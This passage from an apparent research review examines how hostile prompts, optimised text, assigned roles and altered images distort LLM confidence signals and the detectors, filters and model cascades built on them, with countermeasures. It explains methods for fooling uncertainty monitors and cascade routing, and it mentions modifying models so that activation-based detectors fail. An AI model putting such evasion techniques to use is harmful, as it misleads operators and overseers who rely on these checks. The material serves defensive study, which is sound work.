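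| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

Suppose a system samples five answers to each question and flags the question unless all five agree. If the model gives its typical wrong answer with probability 0.70 and its typical right answer with probability 0.90, the system catches about 83% of errors and wrongly flags 41% of right answers. If a demand for certainty raises these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.99, the system catches only 23% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers. The AUROC of this yes-or-no score falls from about 0.71 to 0.59.

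Drawing ten samples instead of five helps when the model still has a substantial probability of giving different answers. When the probability of one answer is 0.99, the extra samples make little difference, and the operator pays for twice as many answers.

### When the sorting step misjudges the answers

An agreement score also depends on the program that compares the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked their sorting model by hand on 300 answers. The model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages.

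Small error rates add up because the procedure compares each new answer with one member of each existing group. If the sorting model correctly matched equivalent answers 92.7% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would put five answers with the same meaning into a single group only about 74% of the time. At 85% accuracy, that would fall to 52%. Real samples often do better because short answers tend to be identical and easy to match.

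Embellished answers are harder to group by meaning. The sorting model groups two answers only if each implies the other. "Athens, where huge crowds filled a marble stadium" implies "Athens", but "Athens" doesn't imply crowds or marble. Five correct answers with different details could be sorted as five different meanings and wrongly flagged as a likely error. The prompt found for GPT-4o-mini asks the model to embellish its certainty, not its facts, so whether it causes this problem depends on whether the model also adds details.

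Sorting can also fail by grouping answers that differ in meaning. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough. Two long answers with the same emphatic phrases would look more alike under this method, even if one names Athens and the other Paris.

Their results show how much information a strict yes-or-no grouping can discard, even without emphatic wording. In one task, GPT-5.4 read amounts from images of handwritten cheques, where a single wrong digit hardly changes the text. Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than guessing. A measure that used degrees of similarity scored 0.774 on the same samples. On summaries of financial texts full of similar names and figures, the two measures scored 0.492 and 0.750.

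So the samples did differ in useful ways, but grouping them hid this. This favours estimators like eccentricity and kernel language entropy, which also use degrees of similarity. But the advantage depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4.1-mini, the graded measure scored only 0.581 on the cheques and 0.468 on the summaries. A measure that responds to small differences in text may also respond to differences in emphasis.

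### Why five samples produce so many ties

Five answers can form groups in only seven ways, so discrete semantic entropy has only seven possible values.

| Group sizes | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |

A test of 1,000 questions must therefore contain many ties, most of them probably at a score of 0. Suppose 700 answers are right and 300 wrong, and the samples agree completely on 60% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The score then can't separate 420 right answers from 60 wrong ones, and those ties alone make up 12% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

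Ties also limit how much an operator can fix after an attack by changing the threshold. A new threshold can correct for a uniform rise in confidence, but if a prompt pushes more wrong answers to a score of exactly 0, no threshold can separate them from the many right answers already there.

Self-Detection, one of the 19 estimators in the 2025 experiment, compares the answers to five paraphrases of a question and can take the same seven values. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds for it on one sample of trivia questions and applied them to another. Its average recall error was 0.082 on Llama-3-8B and 0.110 on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.040 and 0.057 for eccentricity. On mathematics problems, its error was 0.096 and 0.089, compared with 0.023 and 0.028 for eccentricity. Ties are a likely cause of the larger errors, though the paraphrases may also have contributed.

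Full semantic entropy rarely produces ties, because token probabilities give almost every question a slightly different score. Those probabilities also make it vulnerable to emphatic wording. Switching to the discrete version protects against tone, but makes it harder to distinguish between questions with similar scores. Graded measures also avoid many ties, but they can't distinguish between questions whose five answers are identical word for word.

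Ten samples allow 42 groupings. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, ten samples gave the highest average AUROC across six sets of text questions, although the best number varied by set. Calibration seems to need fewer samples, since Biéchy and colleagues found that calibration error fell sharply over the first few and only slightly after about five.

### Confident errors look like knowledge

Even without an attack, agreement-based estimators can't tell a fact that the model knows from a falsehood that it repeats every time.

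*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured semantic entropy across five sampled answers to each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are designed to draw out common misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.060 when the answer was right and 0.115 when it was wrong. Both averages are close to zero on a scale that runs to 1.61, so the samples rarely disagreed much. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.58.

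Probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations, did much better, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.92. The activations therefore differed between true and false answers even when the sampled text showed little sign of it. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and some were GPT-2 models from 2019.

However, the comparison gives the probes an advantage, because Cho and colleagues trained them on answers labelled right or wrong and had the models read those answers instead of writing their own. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA also did poorly on other question sets, with average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model.

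TruthfulQA is an unusually hard case for any method that relies on a model's output. On Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA but between 0.93 and 0.95 on three ordinary question sets, where it was about as good as a method based on the model's activations. Internal signals aren't a safe fallback under attack, since they were less resilient than agreement in the 2025 experiment.

Confident errors are also common on more ordinary tasks. Pawar and colleagues tested three OpenAI models and one of Meta's Llama models on seven question sets, drawing ten answers to each text question and 20 for each cheque. Among the questions on which a model made something up, the share where all its samples formed one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on the financial summaries.

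These shares limit how well discrete semantic entropy can rank answers. A wrong answer with a score of 0 can at best tie with a right one, which counts as half a correct ordering. If a fraction $z$ of the errors have a score of 0, then

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{z}{2}$$

The limit is about 0.81 when 39% of the errors score 0, and 0.505 when 99% do. Some of these errors may score 0 because the grouping method can merge answers that differ by one figure, so better grouping might raise the limit.

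Token probabilities caught some of the errors that agreement missed. Pawar and colleagues computed a score that combines the average uncertainty at each token with the variation in confidence across the samples. Among questions whose samples all fell into one group, errors typically scored higher than sound answers on six of the seven sets. But depending on the set, 21% to 56% of these errors scored below the median sound answer. A score unrelated to correctness would put about half of them there, so the token score ranged from quite helpful to no help.

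One question used by Pawar and colleagues asks for a date. The right answer is December 15, 2022, but the model gets the year wrong and answers December 15, 2021. If repeated samples give the same wrong date and the model also assigns "2021" a high probability, neither the agreement nor the probability reveals the mistake. Because the two signals miss partly different errors, Pawar and colleagues also tested detectors that combine them.

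Disagreement can be misleading too. One question in AmbigQA is how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives different numbers on different runs may be right every time.

Raising the temperature makes samples vary more, but it doesn't reliably expose confident errors. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group dropped only from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. Detectors that combined both signals did best at 1.2, the highest temperature tested, on HotpotQA, but at 0.5 on AmbigQA.

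Holding up better under hostile prompts is an advantage only if the estimator also works well under ordinary ones. With GPT-5.4 and ordinary prompts, discrete semantic entropy scored between 0.481 and 0.624 across the seven sets. The token score was higher on every set, ranging from 0.560 to 0.812. Each set contains at most 200 questions, so small differences mean little. Still, an estimator that starts close to 0.5 has little ranking quality to lose under a hostile prompt.

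### Prompts can also widen the spread of answers

If training has made a model repeat itself, changing the prompt may undo part of the effect. Biéchy and colleagues reformatted harmless questions in three ways and checked whether the answers varied more. They used four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a production model released in July 2026. The questions came from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects; Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very hard expert questions; and SynthPAI, which asks for the gender of the author of invented Reddit posts.

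For each question, the study compared ten answers to reformatted versions with ten answers to the original. The two stronger reformattings raised the entropy of the answers by 65% and 48% on average and cut calibration error by 16% and 14%, without significantly reducing accuracy. The weakest raised entropy by 12% and cut calibration error by 3%.

Biéchy and colleagues attribute the narrow spread to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. For any given question, they describe the trained model with a formula that can be written as

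$$q_\beta(t)\;\propto\;q_0(t)\,e^{R(t)/\beta}$$

Here $t$ is a line of reasoning that leads to an answer, $q_0(t)$ is its probability before this stage, $q_\beta(t)$ is its probability afterwards, and $R(t)$ is its reward. The sign $\propto$ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A small $\beta$ greatly magnifies differences in reward.

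Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and that the first earns a reward one point higher.

| Stage | Probability of the first answer | All 5 samples agree on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 8% |
| After, with $\beta=1$ | 0.80 | 33% |
| After, with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.92 | 65% |
| After, with $\beta=0.25$ | 0.99 | 94% |

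The formula doesn't require the first answer to be correct. If training favours a wrong answer to a question, the model will repeat that answer almost every time.

In this account, reformatting a question has the same effect as raising $\beta$. Biéchy and colleagues prove that this lowers calibration error if the model starts out overconfident and the change is mild enough to keep it overconfident and leave its most common answer the same. With many samples, average agreement then falls while accuracy stays almost constant, so the gap between them shrinks.

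The evidence that reformatting works this way is indirect, as Biéchy and colleagues acknowledge. Their account predicts more varied answers and more varied reasoning, and they found both. On the three models whose reasoning they could read, the stronger reformattings made the written reasoning 15% and 28% less similar from one sample to the next. But making a question harder to read might have the same effects. To address this, they repeated the test on GSM8K, where the models were already right about 95% of the time. Reformatting didn't significantly harm accuracy or calibration there, whereas random noise did.

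The gains were weaker on GPT-5.6 Luna than the averages suggest. Its answer entropy rose by about 60% under both of the stronger reformattings, but the improvement in calibration error was statistically significant for only one of them, on SynthPAI, where the error fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With unchanged questions, the model was right 61% of the time on SynthPAI. If nearly all of the 0.32 error came from overconfidence, its ten answers agreed about 93% of the time on average. So confident errors remain common in at least one production model of 2026, on a task where the text often doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer.

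Rephrasing questions can make a model's answers more varied and better calibrated but less accurate. Biéchy and colleagues also had each model rephrase the questions before answering them. On SuperGPQA, this raised the entropy of one DeepSeek model's answers to 2.6 times its original level and cut its calibration error from 0.33 to 0.28. But its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, perhaps because the rephrasing changed what some questions asked.

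Biéchy and colleagues found that a prompt can change how much a reasoning model's answers vary without significantly changing its accuracy. They focused on calibration, so their results don't establish that wider variation makes agreement better at ranking wrong answers below right ones. They also didn't test demands for confidence. Such a demand might reduce variation, but models that already repeat themselves this often may have little left to reduce.

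## What prompts do to the confidence a model reports

Agreement among a model's answers is hard to fake because the model writes each one without seeing the others. Self-checking methods are easier to manipulate because the model rates its own answer, and a prompt can include instructions on what rating to give.

P(True) is the probability the model gives to the token "true" when it judges the answer. Stated confidence is a number the model writes, here from 0 to 100. In the 2025 experiment, the judging prompt for P(True) also contained other sampled answers, labelled "brainstormed ideas".

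The same pressure can affect these two scores differently. Suppose a demand for confidence multiplies the odds of "true" by 7 for every answer. A P(True) of 0.50 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.98, so the second answer still ranks higher. But a model that writes its confidence mostly in round numbers might report 100 for both answers, so they could no longer be ranked.

### Whether the demand reaches the judging prompt

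A demand for confidence may be in the prompt only when the model answers, or also when it rates its confidence in that answer. The demand can directly affect the rating only in the second case.

Both arrangements occur in practice. An operator can leave its own request for a confident tone out of the judging call. A user's demand is harder to leave out because it is part of the question, so a judging prompt that copies the question also includes the demand.

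Bakman and colleagues formally describe the demand and the question together as a new question, which suggests that the demand stayed in the judging prompts. Taken literally, this description puts the demand in the question field of both prompts, a few lines below an instruction to be "honest". But they don't confirm this, so the drop in ranking quality for these two estimators could come from the demand's effect on the judge, from changed answers, or from both. Researchers could separate these effects by having the model judge the same emphatic answers with and without the demand in the question field.

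### Telling a model how confident to be

A demand for confidence can have a very large effect on the confidence a model reports if the model reads the demand while rating itself. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, added twelve short phrases about confidence to questions for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. The table gives the average stated confidence for four of these phrases. In the direct format, the model gives only an answer and a confidence percentage, while in the stepwise format it also rates each step of its reasoning, and the ratings are combined into one score.

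| Phrase added to the question | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, stepwise | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (approximate) | 87 | 72 | 95 | 70 |
| "Be overconfident" | 100.0 | 84.5 | 96.9 | 80.8 |
| "I'm 100% confident" | 98.4 | 71.3 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Request for a high score | 95.6 | 78.8 | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Request for a low score | 25.6 | 55.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |

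Two words were enough to bring Llama-3-8B's average confidence to 100.0 out of 100 in the direct format, so almost every answer must have had the same score. Obadinma and Zhu don't report ranking quality, but with scores this uniform, AUROC must be close to 0.5. The two words also changed 55% of the answers that the model had originally got right.

The phrases lowered confidence much more than they raised it, because it started near the top of the scale. A small rise can still distort the ranking more than a large fall, because scores pushed to the top become equal, while scores that fall to the middle can remain different.

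The placement of a phrase also affected reported confidence. In the direct format, "I'm 100% confident" raised Llama-3-8B's average to 98.4 when it followed the question but only to 90.2 when it was in the system prompt, the instructions an operator writes. The other phrases also generally raised confidence more when they followed the question, especially on GPT-3.5.

### Attacks that lower stated confidence

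The phrases were a side experiment for Obadinma and Zhu, who mainly studied attacks that lower stated confidence without asking for a lower number. In these attacks, a program makes small changes to the wording of a question, keeps those that reduce the model's confidence, and uses an automatic measure to reject any that alter the meaning too much. They used 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), TruthfulQA and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that require several facts).

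Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Confidence fell on between under 5% and 85% of questions, depending on the model, question set and attack. When it fell, the drop was typically about 20 points. The table shows results for two larger models, averaged over the three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence.

| Model and type of change | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions with a fall | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
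|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, words replaced, swapped or removed | about 6 | 46.7% | 25.0% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o, misspellings and substitutions | 4.8 | 37.9% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, words replaced, swapped or removed | 4.7 | 32.5% | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, misspellings and substitutions | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.0% | 29.5% |

Attacks aimed at a model's confidence often changed its answers instead. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step on TruthfulQA, word changes lowered its average confidence from 89.0 to 87.7 but changed 17% of its right answers and 49% of its wrong ones.

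The paper's finding that attacks changed up to 100% of right answers is weak evidence. The 100% figure comes from Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA. Judging by the published percentages, the model got only 7 of 200 questions right in the step-by-step format before the attacks. Random guessing among four options would get about 50 right, so the program that extracted the answers may often have failed.

A second kind of attack searches for one string of words that lowers confidence on any question when added to the system prompt. Of these attacks, it is the most similar to a prompt that demands confidence, though it works in the opposite direction. The largest average fall was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B on one question set. Across all sets and formats, the average fall was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. Random words related to confidence lowered it by only 0.3 and 0.8 points respectively.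 But on Llama-3-8B those random words changed 45% of right answers, compared with 56% for the optimised string, so most of the changed answers can't be attributed to the search.

Stated confidence can also fall less than it should. In another test, GPT-3.5 classified film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Its accuracy dropped from 100% to about 86%, but its confidence fell by only 2 to 5 points. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted the words of a question one by one, average confidence stayed within 15 points of where it started, even after most of the question was gone.

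### Why common defences failed

The defences tested were developed against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Two of them rewrite the incoming prompt to try to break the attack. One paraphrases it, and the other, SmoothLLM, alters it at random. This is a reasonable way to stop a forbidden reply, since slight changes to a harmless reply do no damage, but any change to the prompt may also change a confidence score.

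On Llama-3-8B, rewriting changed the stated confidence on 34% to 100% of prompts that contained no attack, depending on the defence, question set and format. In one case it made the attack worse. With a paraphrased attack in the prompt, direct-format confidence on medical questions was 34.5 points below normal, whereas the attack without any defence had lowered it by less than 14 points on every question set.

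Filters did little better. One filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but these attacks used natural sentences, and the majority got through in most cases. A plain request to be confident is just as natural and keeps its meaning when paraphrased, so these defences would probably do little against it either.

Asking for the answer and the confidence in separate steps also helped little. In self-checking methods, a separate judging call therefore doesn't protect the confidence rating if the call still includes the altered question.

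### Confidence that depends on an assigned role

A prompt can change reported confidence without mentioning confidence. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, asked Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate how many of ten science questions they could answer correctly and, separately, to answer them. The questions ranged from high-school to expert level. Some prompts assigned the model a role, such as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person.

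All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, with similar accuracy in both roles. To allow for any real difference in accuracy, Xu and colleagues calculated

$$(C_{\text{role}}-A_{\text{role}})-(C_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{self}})$$

where $C$ is the estimated score and $A$ the actual one. Suppose a model with no assigned role expects 7 right answers and gets 6. If it expects 9 as an expert and still gets 6, the result is 2. If it expects 4 as a layman and gets 6, the result is −3.

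Demographic roles had similar effects. Taking on any human role tended to make the models other than GPT-4o underconfident, and the size of the effect followed stereotypes. For example, models reported less confidence when given female roles than when given other gender identities, and more when given middle-aged roles than when given other ages.

If reported confidence reflected only the model's knowledge, assigning a new role would change it only when the answers also changed. Part of the reported number must therefore come from what the prompt suggests a person in that role would claim. A reported confidence of 90% is poor evidence of knowledge unless the reader also knows what role the prompt assigned.

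The estimates may still contain useful information. If a role raises all the estimates by a similar amount, hard questions will still get lower estimates than easy ones. The experiment can't show whether this holds for individual answers, because each estimate covered ten questions.

Xu and colleagues also found that models were better calibrated when they estimated their score without answering the questions. The fairest comparison is with a prompt that asks for ten answers and an estimate together. Averaged over nine question sets, separating the two tasks cut calibration error from 24.7% to 14.5% for Llama-3-70B, from 38.7% to 13.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet, and from 17.9% to 13.2% for GPT-4o. (The paper's column of averages swaps the figures for the last two models.) But on college biology, where Llama-3-70B got 90% right, its calibration error rose from 5.0% to 17.1%, probably because its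 estimates had become too low.

An operator can use such an estimate to learn which subjects are hard for a model, but not to judge a particular answer, because the model makes the estimate without answering the question.

### The model's answer or the user's

Reported confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's turn in a chat, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

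The table shows how much higher confidence was on multiple-choice questions from MMLU when the answer was in the model's turn. The researchers converted the verbal scale's seven levels, from "very low" to "very high", into numbers.

| How the model gave its confidence | Average difference (points) | Smallest | Largest | Average increase in calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.0 | 31.2 | 9.8 |
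| Percentage | 18.1 | 1.5 | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| Verbal scale | 26.8 | 2.5 | 46.1 | 26.1 |

According to the paper's summary, models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers. That figure is close to the average increase on the verbal scale, and the increases for some models were well above it. The confidence that Llama 3.1 70B gave as a percentage or in words hardly changed.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't let the models choose their "own" answers but put each of the four options in the model's turn, so three quarters of these answers were wrong. The advantage is that the two conditions differ only in who appears to have written the answer.

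They suggest using the effect as a remedy. When asking for a confidence rating, an operator can present the model's answer as the user's, which requires no retraining. In the experiment, this removed the extra calibration error shown in the last column of the table.

But when so many of the rated answers are wrong, simply lowering confidence in all of them improves calibration. If a model reports 0.9 for each of four options and only one is right, its calibration error is 0.65. If the new presentation makes it report 0.6 for each, the error drops to 0.35, but the model is no better at telling the right option from the wrong ones. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it chose, which is right far more often than one time in four, so the same fall in confidence could make it underconfident. The gain in calibration therefore doesn't show that the remedy would help a detector rank answers.

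The wording in the 2025 experiment may have had a similar effect. The prompt for stated confidence describes the answer as one "that you generated", while the prompt for P(True) refers only to a "generated answer". Bakman and colleagues didn't test whether this difference mattered.

### Which signals are easiest to move

Stated confidence is the easiest kind of confidence to change with a direct order, because a prompt can specify the number to report. Bland rewordings of the instructions hardly changed it in Xia and colleagues' test. However, assigning the model a role can change it even when the prompt doesn't mention confidence. The evidence that direct orders change stated confidence is strong for the two older models that Obadinma and Zhu tested, but newer models may be less affected.

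P(True) seems harder to push to an extreme, because the score comes from a probability instead of a number the model writes. It was also less sensitive than the other two measures to who appeared to have given the answer. Obadinma and Zhu didn't include P(True), so the main evidence on how a demand for confidence affects it is the 2025 experiment, and there is uncertainty about that experiment's judging prompt.

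An instruction can't set token probabilities to a chosen value, but Kim and Kang's experiment showed that it can change them a great deal. Agreement among the model's answers is the hardest measure to change, because a prompt has to change which answers the model gives, or at least how a sorting program groups them.

Scores that prompts can shift more easily don't necessarily lose more ranking quality. In the 2025 experiment, estimators based on token probabilities lost the most on GPT-4o-mini, even though stated confidence is easier to shift. Stated confidence may lose less because it often ranks answers less well to begin with. In Xia and colleagues' results for TriviaQA, it ranked them less well than length-normalised likelihood under ordinary prompts.

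## Relying on confidence signals when the prompt may be hostile

A distorted confidence score does harm only when a system acts on it. Most such systems respond to a low score by withholding the answer, sending it to a person, or passing the question to a larger model.

### Withheld answers and human review

Suppose a service gets 10,000 questions a day and its model answers 2,000 of them wrongly. The service withholds every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. This blocks 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so the service releases 6,800 answers, of which 400 (5.9%) are wrong. If prompts that demand confidence halve both rates, the service releases 8,400 answers, of which 1,200 (14.3%) are wrong. The share of questions answered rises from 68% to 84%, so an operator who tracks only that figure would think the service had improved.

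Staff can often review only a fixed number of answers, so how answers are ranked by confidence matters more than any threshold. If they check the 1,000 most doubtful answers a day, those might include 600 errors with a good ranking but only about 200 with a useless one, the same as in a random sample. The emphatic wording might also sway the staff, but Bakman and colleagues didn't test human reviewers.

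A user who gets a doubtful answer past a filter mostly harms themselves. Others are harmed when the operator's own instructions ask for a confident tone, because more errors then reach every user. Others are also harmed when someone plants a demand for confidence in a document that other people's systems read.

### Small models that pass questions to large ones

In a cascade, a small, cheap model answers first, and a decision rule either releases that answer or passes the question to a larger, more expensive model. Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, cite a system that cost up to 98.3% less than running the large model on every question. Most cascades use a separate small language model as the decision rule. Others use signals discussed in earlier sections, such as the first model's stated confidence, agreement among its answers or its first-token probabilities.

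A demand for confidence would make such a cascade call the large model less often and answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose the small model is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, and the large model would get 95% of those 700 right and 75% of the other 300. If the rule sends the large model 240 of the small model's errors and 140 of its right answers, the cascade gets 873 questions right with 380 calls to the large model. If the demand cuts those numbers to 90 and 35, the cascade gets 766 right with 125 calls.

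Sun and colleagues measured losses of this kind by adding optimised text to the questions. When the attacker knew the system's components, the largest relative changes, each from a separate setting, were an 84.6% fall in accuracy, a 148.9% rise in token cost and a 108.9% rise in running time. On a set of news headlines, text optimised to reduce accuracy lowered it from 78% to 23% and also cut the cost by 46%. Text optimised to increase cost raised it by 67% and lowered accuracy to 63%.

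The attack was weaker, but still harmful, when Sun and colleagues reused text optimised on open models against three cascades of commercial models.

| Cascade | Accuracy of the cascade | Small model alone | Large model alone | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.5% → 76.0% | 82.5% → 75.0% | 94.5% → 87.0% | −15% |
| B | 94.0% → 74.5% | 81.5% → 71.0% | 94.0% → 88.0% | −45% |
| C | 91.0% → 75.5% | 80.0% → 72.0% | 92.0% → 89.0% | −26% |

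In cascade B, the large model alone would still have answered 88% of the altered questions correctly. The cascade answered only 74.5% correctly, so most of the loss came from questions that never reached the large model.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, instead altered images to make a small model less confident in its answers about them. The threshold was set to pass 10% of ordinary questions to a large model, but nearly all questions about the altered images were passed on. Accuracy in a cascade of Google's Gemma models rose from 74.4% to 89.7% on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, and from 40.2% to 55.1% on the harder MMMU. The attacker gets better answers, and the provider pays for almost ten times as many calls to the large model.

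Measuring agreement among responses gave no protection against this attack. On MMMU, the average word overlap among five responses from a small Qwen model fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The lowest possible value is 0.20, because the measure also compares each response with itself, so the five responses shared almost no words.

Neither study tested a demand for certainty. The closest test was a comparison in which Liu and colleagues used an ordinary instruction telling the model to argue against its first choice before answering. This only moderately raised the share of questions passed to the next model in the cascade. Plain instructions may therefore do much less damage to a cascade than optimised inputs.

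Someone who can alter the model itself can do more than someone who controls only the prompt. In *CORVUS*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2026) modified four open models so that detectors reading their internal signals worked less well.

### Access to token probabilities

The signals a user can compute depend on what the provider exposes. Anyone running an open model can compute all of them, but a user of a commercial model gets only the text and perhaps the token probabilities.

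OpenAI's policy has varied by model and setting. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum active in March 2026, reasoning models don't support token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, a user reports that those two models did return token probabilities with reasoning switched off, but not when the answer also had to be in a fixed data format. The user wanted the probabilities as a confidence signal for classification labels, and classification systems often need such a format.

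According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, its interface for requests written for OpenAI's software ignores any request for token probabilities. It also returns only one answer per request, so five samples take five requests, and treats any temperature above 1 as 1.

These rules change with new releases, so a user should send a test request to the model they plan to use. Where a provider withholds token probabilities, the user loses the signals that the prompts damaged most on GPT-4o-mini. The user can still measure agreement among answers, the most resilient signal in that experiment, and ask for stated confidence, the easiest to change with a direct order.

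### Scoring the answer without the untrusted instruction

None of the papers behind the six countermeasures below tested them against a prompt that demands confidence. Two of the countermeasures resemble estimators from the 2025 experiment, so its results give some indirect evidence about those two.

The most direct countermeasure is to generate the answer $\hat y$ from the full prompt, then compute its uncertainty with only the question as context, without the instruction. The score is $U(x,\hat y)$ instead of $U(p+x,\hat y)$, where $p$ is the instruction and $x$ is the question. The user still gets an answer in the requested tone.

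With an agreement-based score, the operator samples new answers without the instruction to be certain and counts how many match the released one. Suppose that instruction makes the model answer "Paris" every time it is asked where the first modern Olympic Games were held. Without the instruction, five samples give Athens three times, Paris once and Olympia once. The released answer matches only one of the five, so the system flags it.

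To use a log-probability score, the operator recomputes the answer's token probabilities after a neutral prompt. A program must first cut the text down to the answer itself, because emphatic words that were likely under the demand for confidence become unlikely without it. The neutral prompt should also ask for a short answer, because token scores ranked answers poorly in Kim and Kang's experiment when the prompt contained only the question.

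An answer tends to score higher under the prompt that produced it, so an answer the model gave only because of an instruction should score lower when rescored without that instruction. This helps catch errors the instruction caused, but it also flags correct answers that the model reached only because of an instruction, such as one to work step by step.

Computing log-probabilities takes little extra compute, because the model only has to process the existing answer, not generate a new one. The operator needs an interface that scores supplied text, which an open model provides. Measuring agreement requires generating a new set of samples.

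Separating the instruction from the question is harder. An operator can easily leave out its own request for a confident tone, but a user's demand may be in the same sentence as the question. A second model asked to extract the question would then have to read the demand too. A planted instruction may be in a document that the model needs to answer the question.

### Sampling over paraphrases

Instead of asking the same question several times, a system can reword it and ask each version once. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, argue that a model's answers to one wording may reflect that wording more than the question's meaning. They represent each answer as a list of numbers $Y$ and split its variance into two parts:

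$$\text{Var}(Y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid x,\theta)\big]+\text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,\theta]\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the wording of question $x$. The first part measures how much the answers vary under a single wording, and the second measures how much the average answer changes from one wording to another. Asking the question repeatedly with the same wording reveals only the first part.

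The table compares the AUROC when all answers come from one wording with the AUROC when the same number of answers is spread over six wordings. GPT-3.5 gave six answers to each question, and the Llama 2 models gave twelve. The score is semantic entropy for GPT-3.5 and total variance for Llama 2.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.756 → 0.803 | 0.602 → 0.620 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 0.792 → 0.836 | 0.681 → 0.731 |
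| Llama 2 base model, same size | 0.875 → 0.881 | 0.778 → 0.779 |

The base model hardly benefited, which suggests that later training made the chat model more sensitive to wording. On GPT-3.5, paraphrasing and raising the temperature both improved the ranking, but only raising the temperature lowered accuracy.

But rewording a question doesn't remove an instruction to sound certain. If the paraphrasing program rewrites the whole message, all six versions may still demand certainty. If it rewrites only the question, the same demand precedes each version. The operator would also have to vary or drop the demand to weaken it.

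Self-Detection already samples over paraphrases, and it belongs to the family of methods that held up best in the 2025 experiment. But that result is for the whole family, so it doesn't show whether paraphrasing helped.

The number of answers stays the same, but the system must also write the paraphrases. Any paraphrase that changes the question's meaning will produce disagreement even when the model knows the answer.

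### Setting thresholds on the prompts in use

An operator can calibrate the threshold using the instructions that the live system will receive. Bakman and colleagues advise operators to match the calibration questions to the live ones, and the same reasoning applies to instructions.

This takes less work than it may seem, because the operator can reuse the same questions and reference answers with every instruction. Testing 500 questions under four instructions means grading 2,000 answers. Setting a threshold precisely requires a fair number of errors. If the model gets 100 of the questions wrong and the threshold catches 80 of those errors, the standard error of that 80% is about 4 percentage points.

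A new threshold can't repair a damaged ranking, and it fits only the instructions that the operator thought to include. In the earlier example where confidence rose evenly, the threshold had to move from 0.75 to 0.95 to keep catching both errors. If the system can't identify which users sent the demand and applies 0.95 to everyone, it flags all five ordinary answers and three of the five given under the demand. It catches every error, but only two of the ten answers get through.

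### Adding a correctness probe

Entropy can't distinguish a known fact from a confident error. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) combine entropy with a probe trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer will be right. A second classifier merges the two scores. When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered trivia questions, many of its right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the probe could still distinguish some of the right answers from the wrong ones.

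The tests covered four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of trivia questions and two sets of medical and biological ones. How much the probe helped depended heavily on which score it was added to. Adding it to the mean log-probability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. For Gemma on TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.756.

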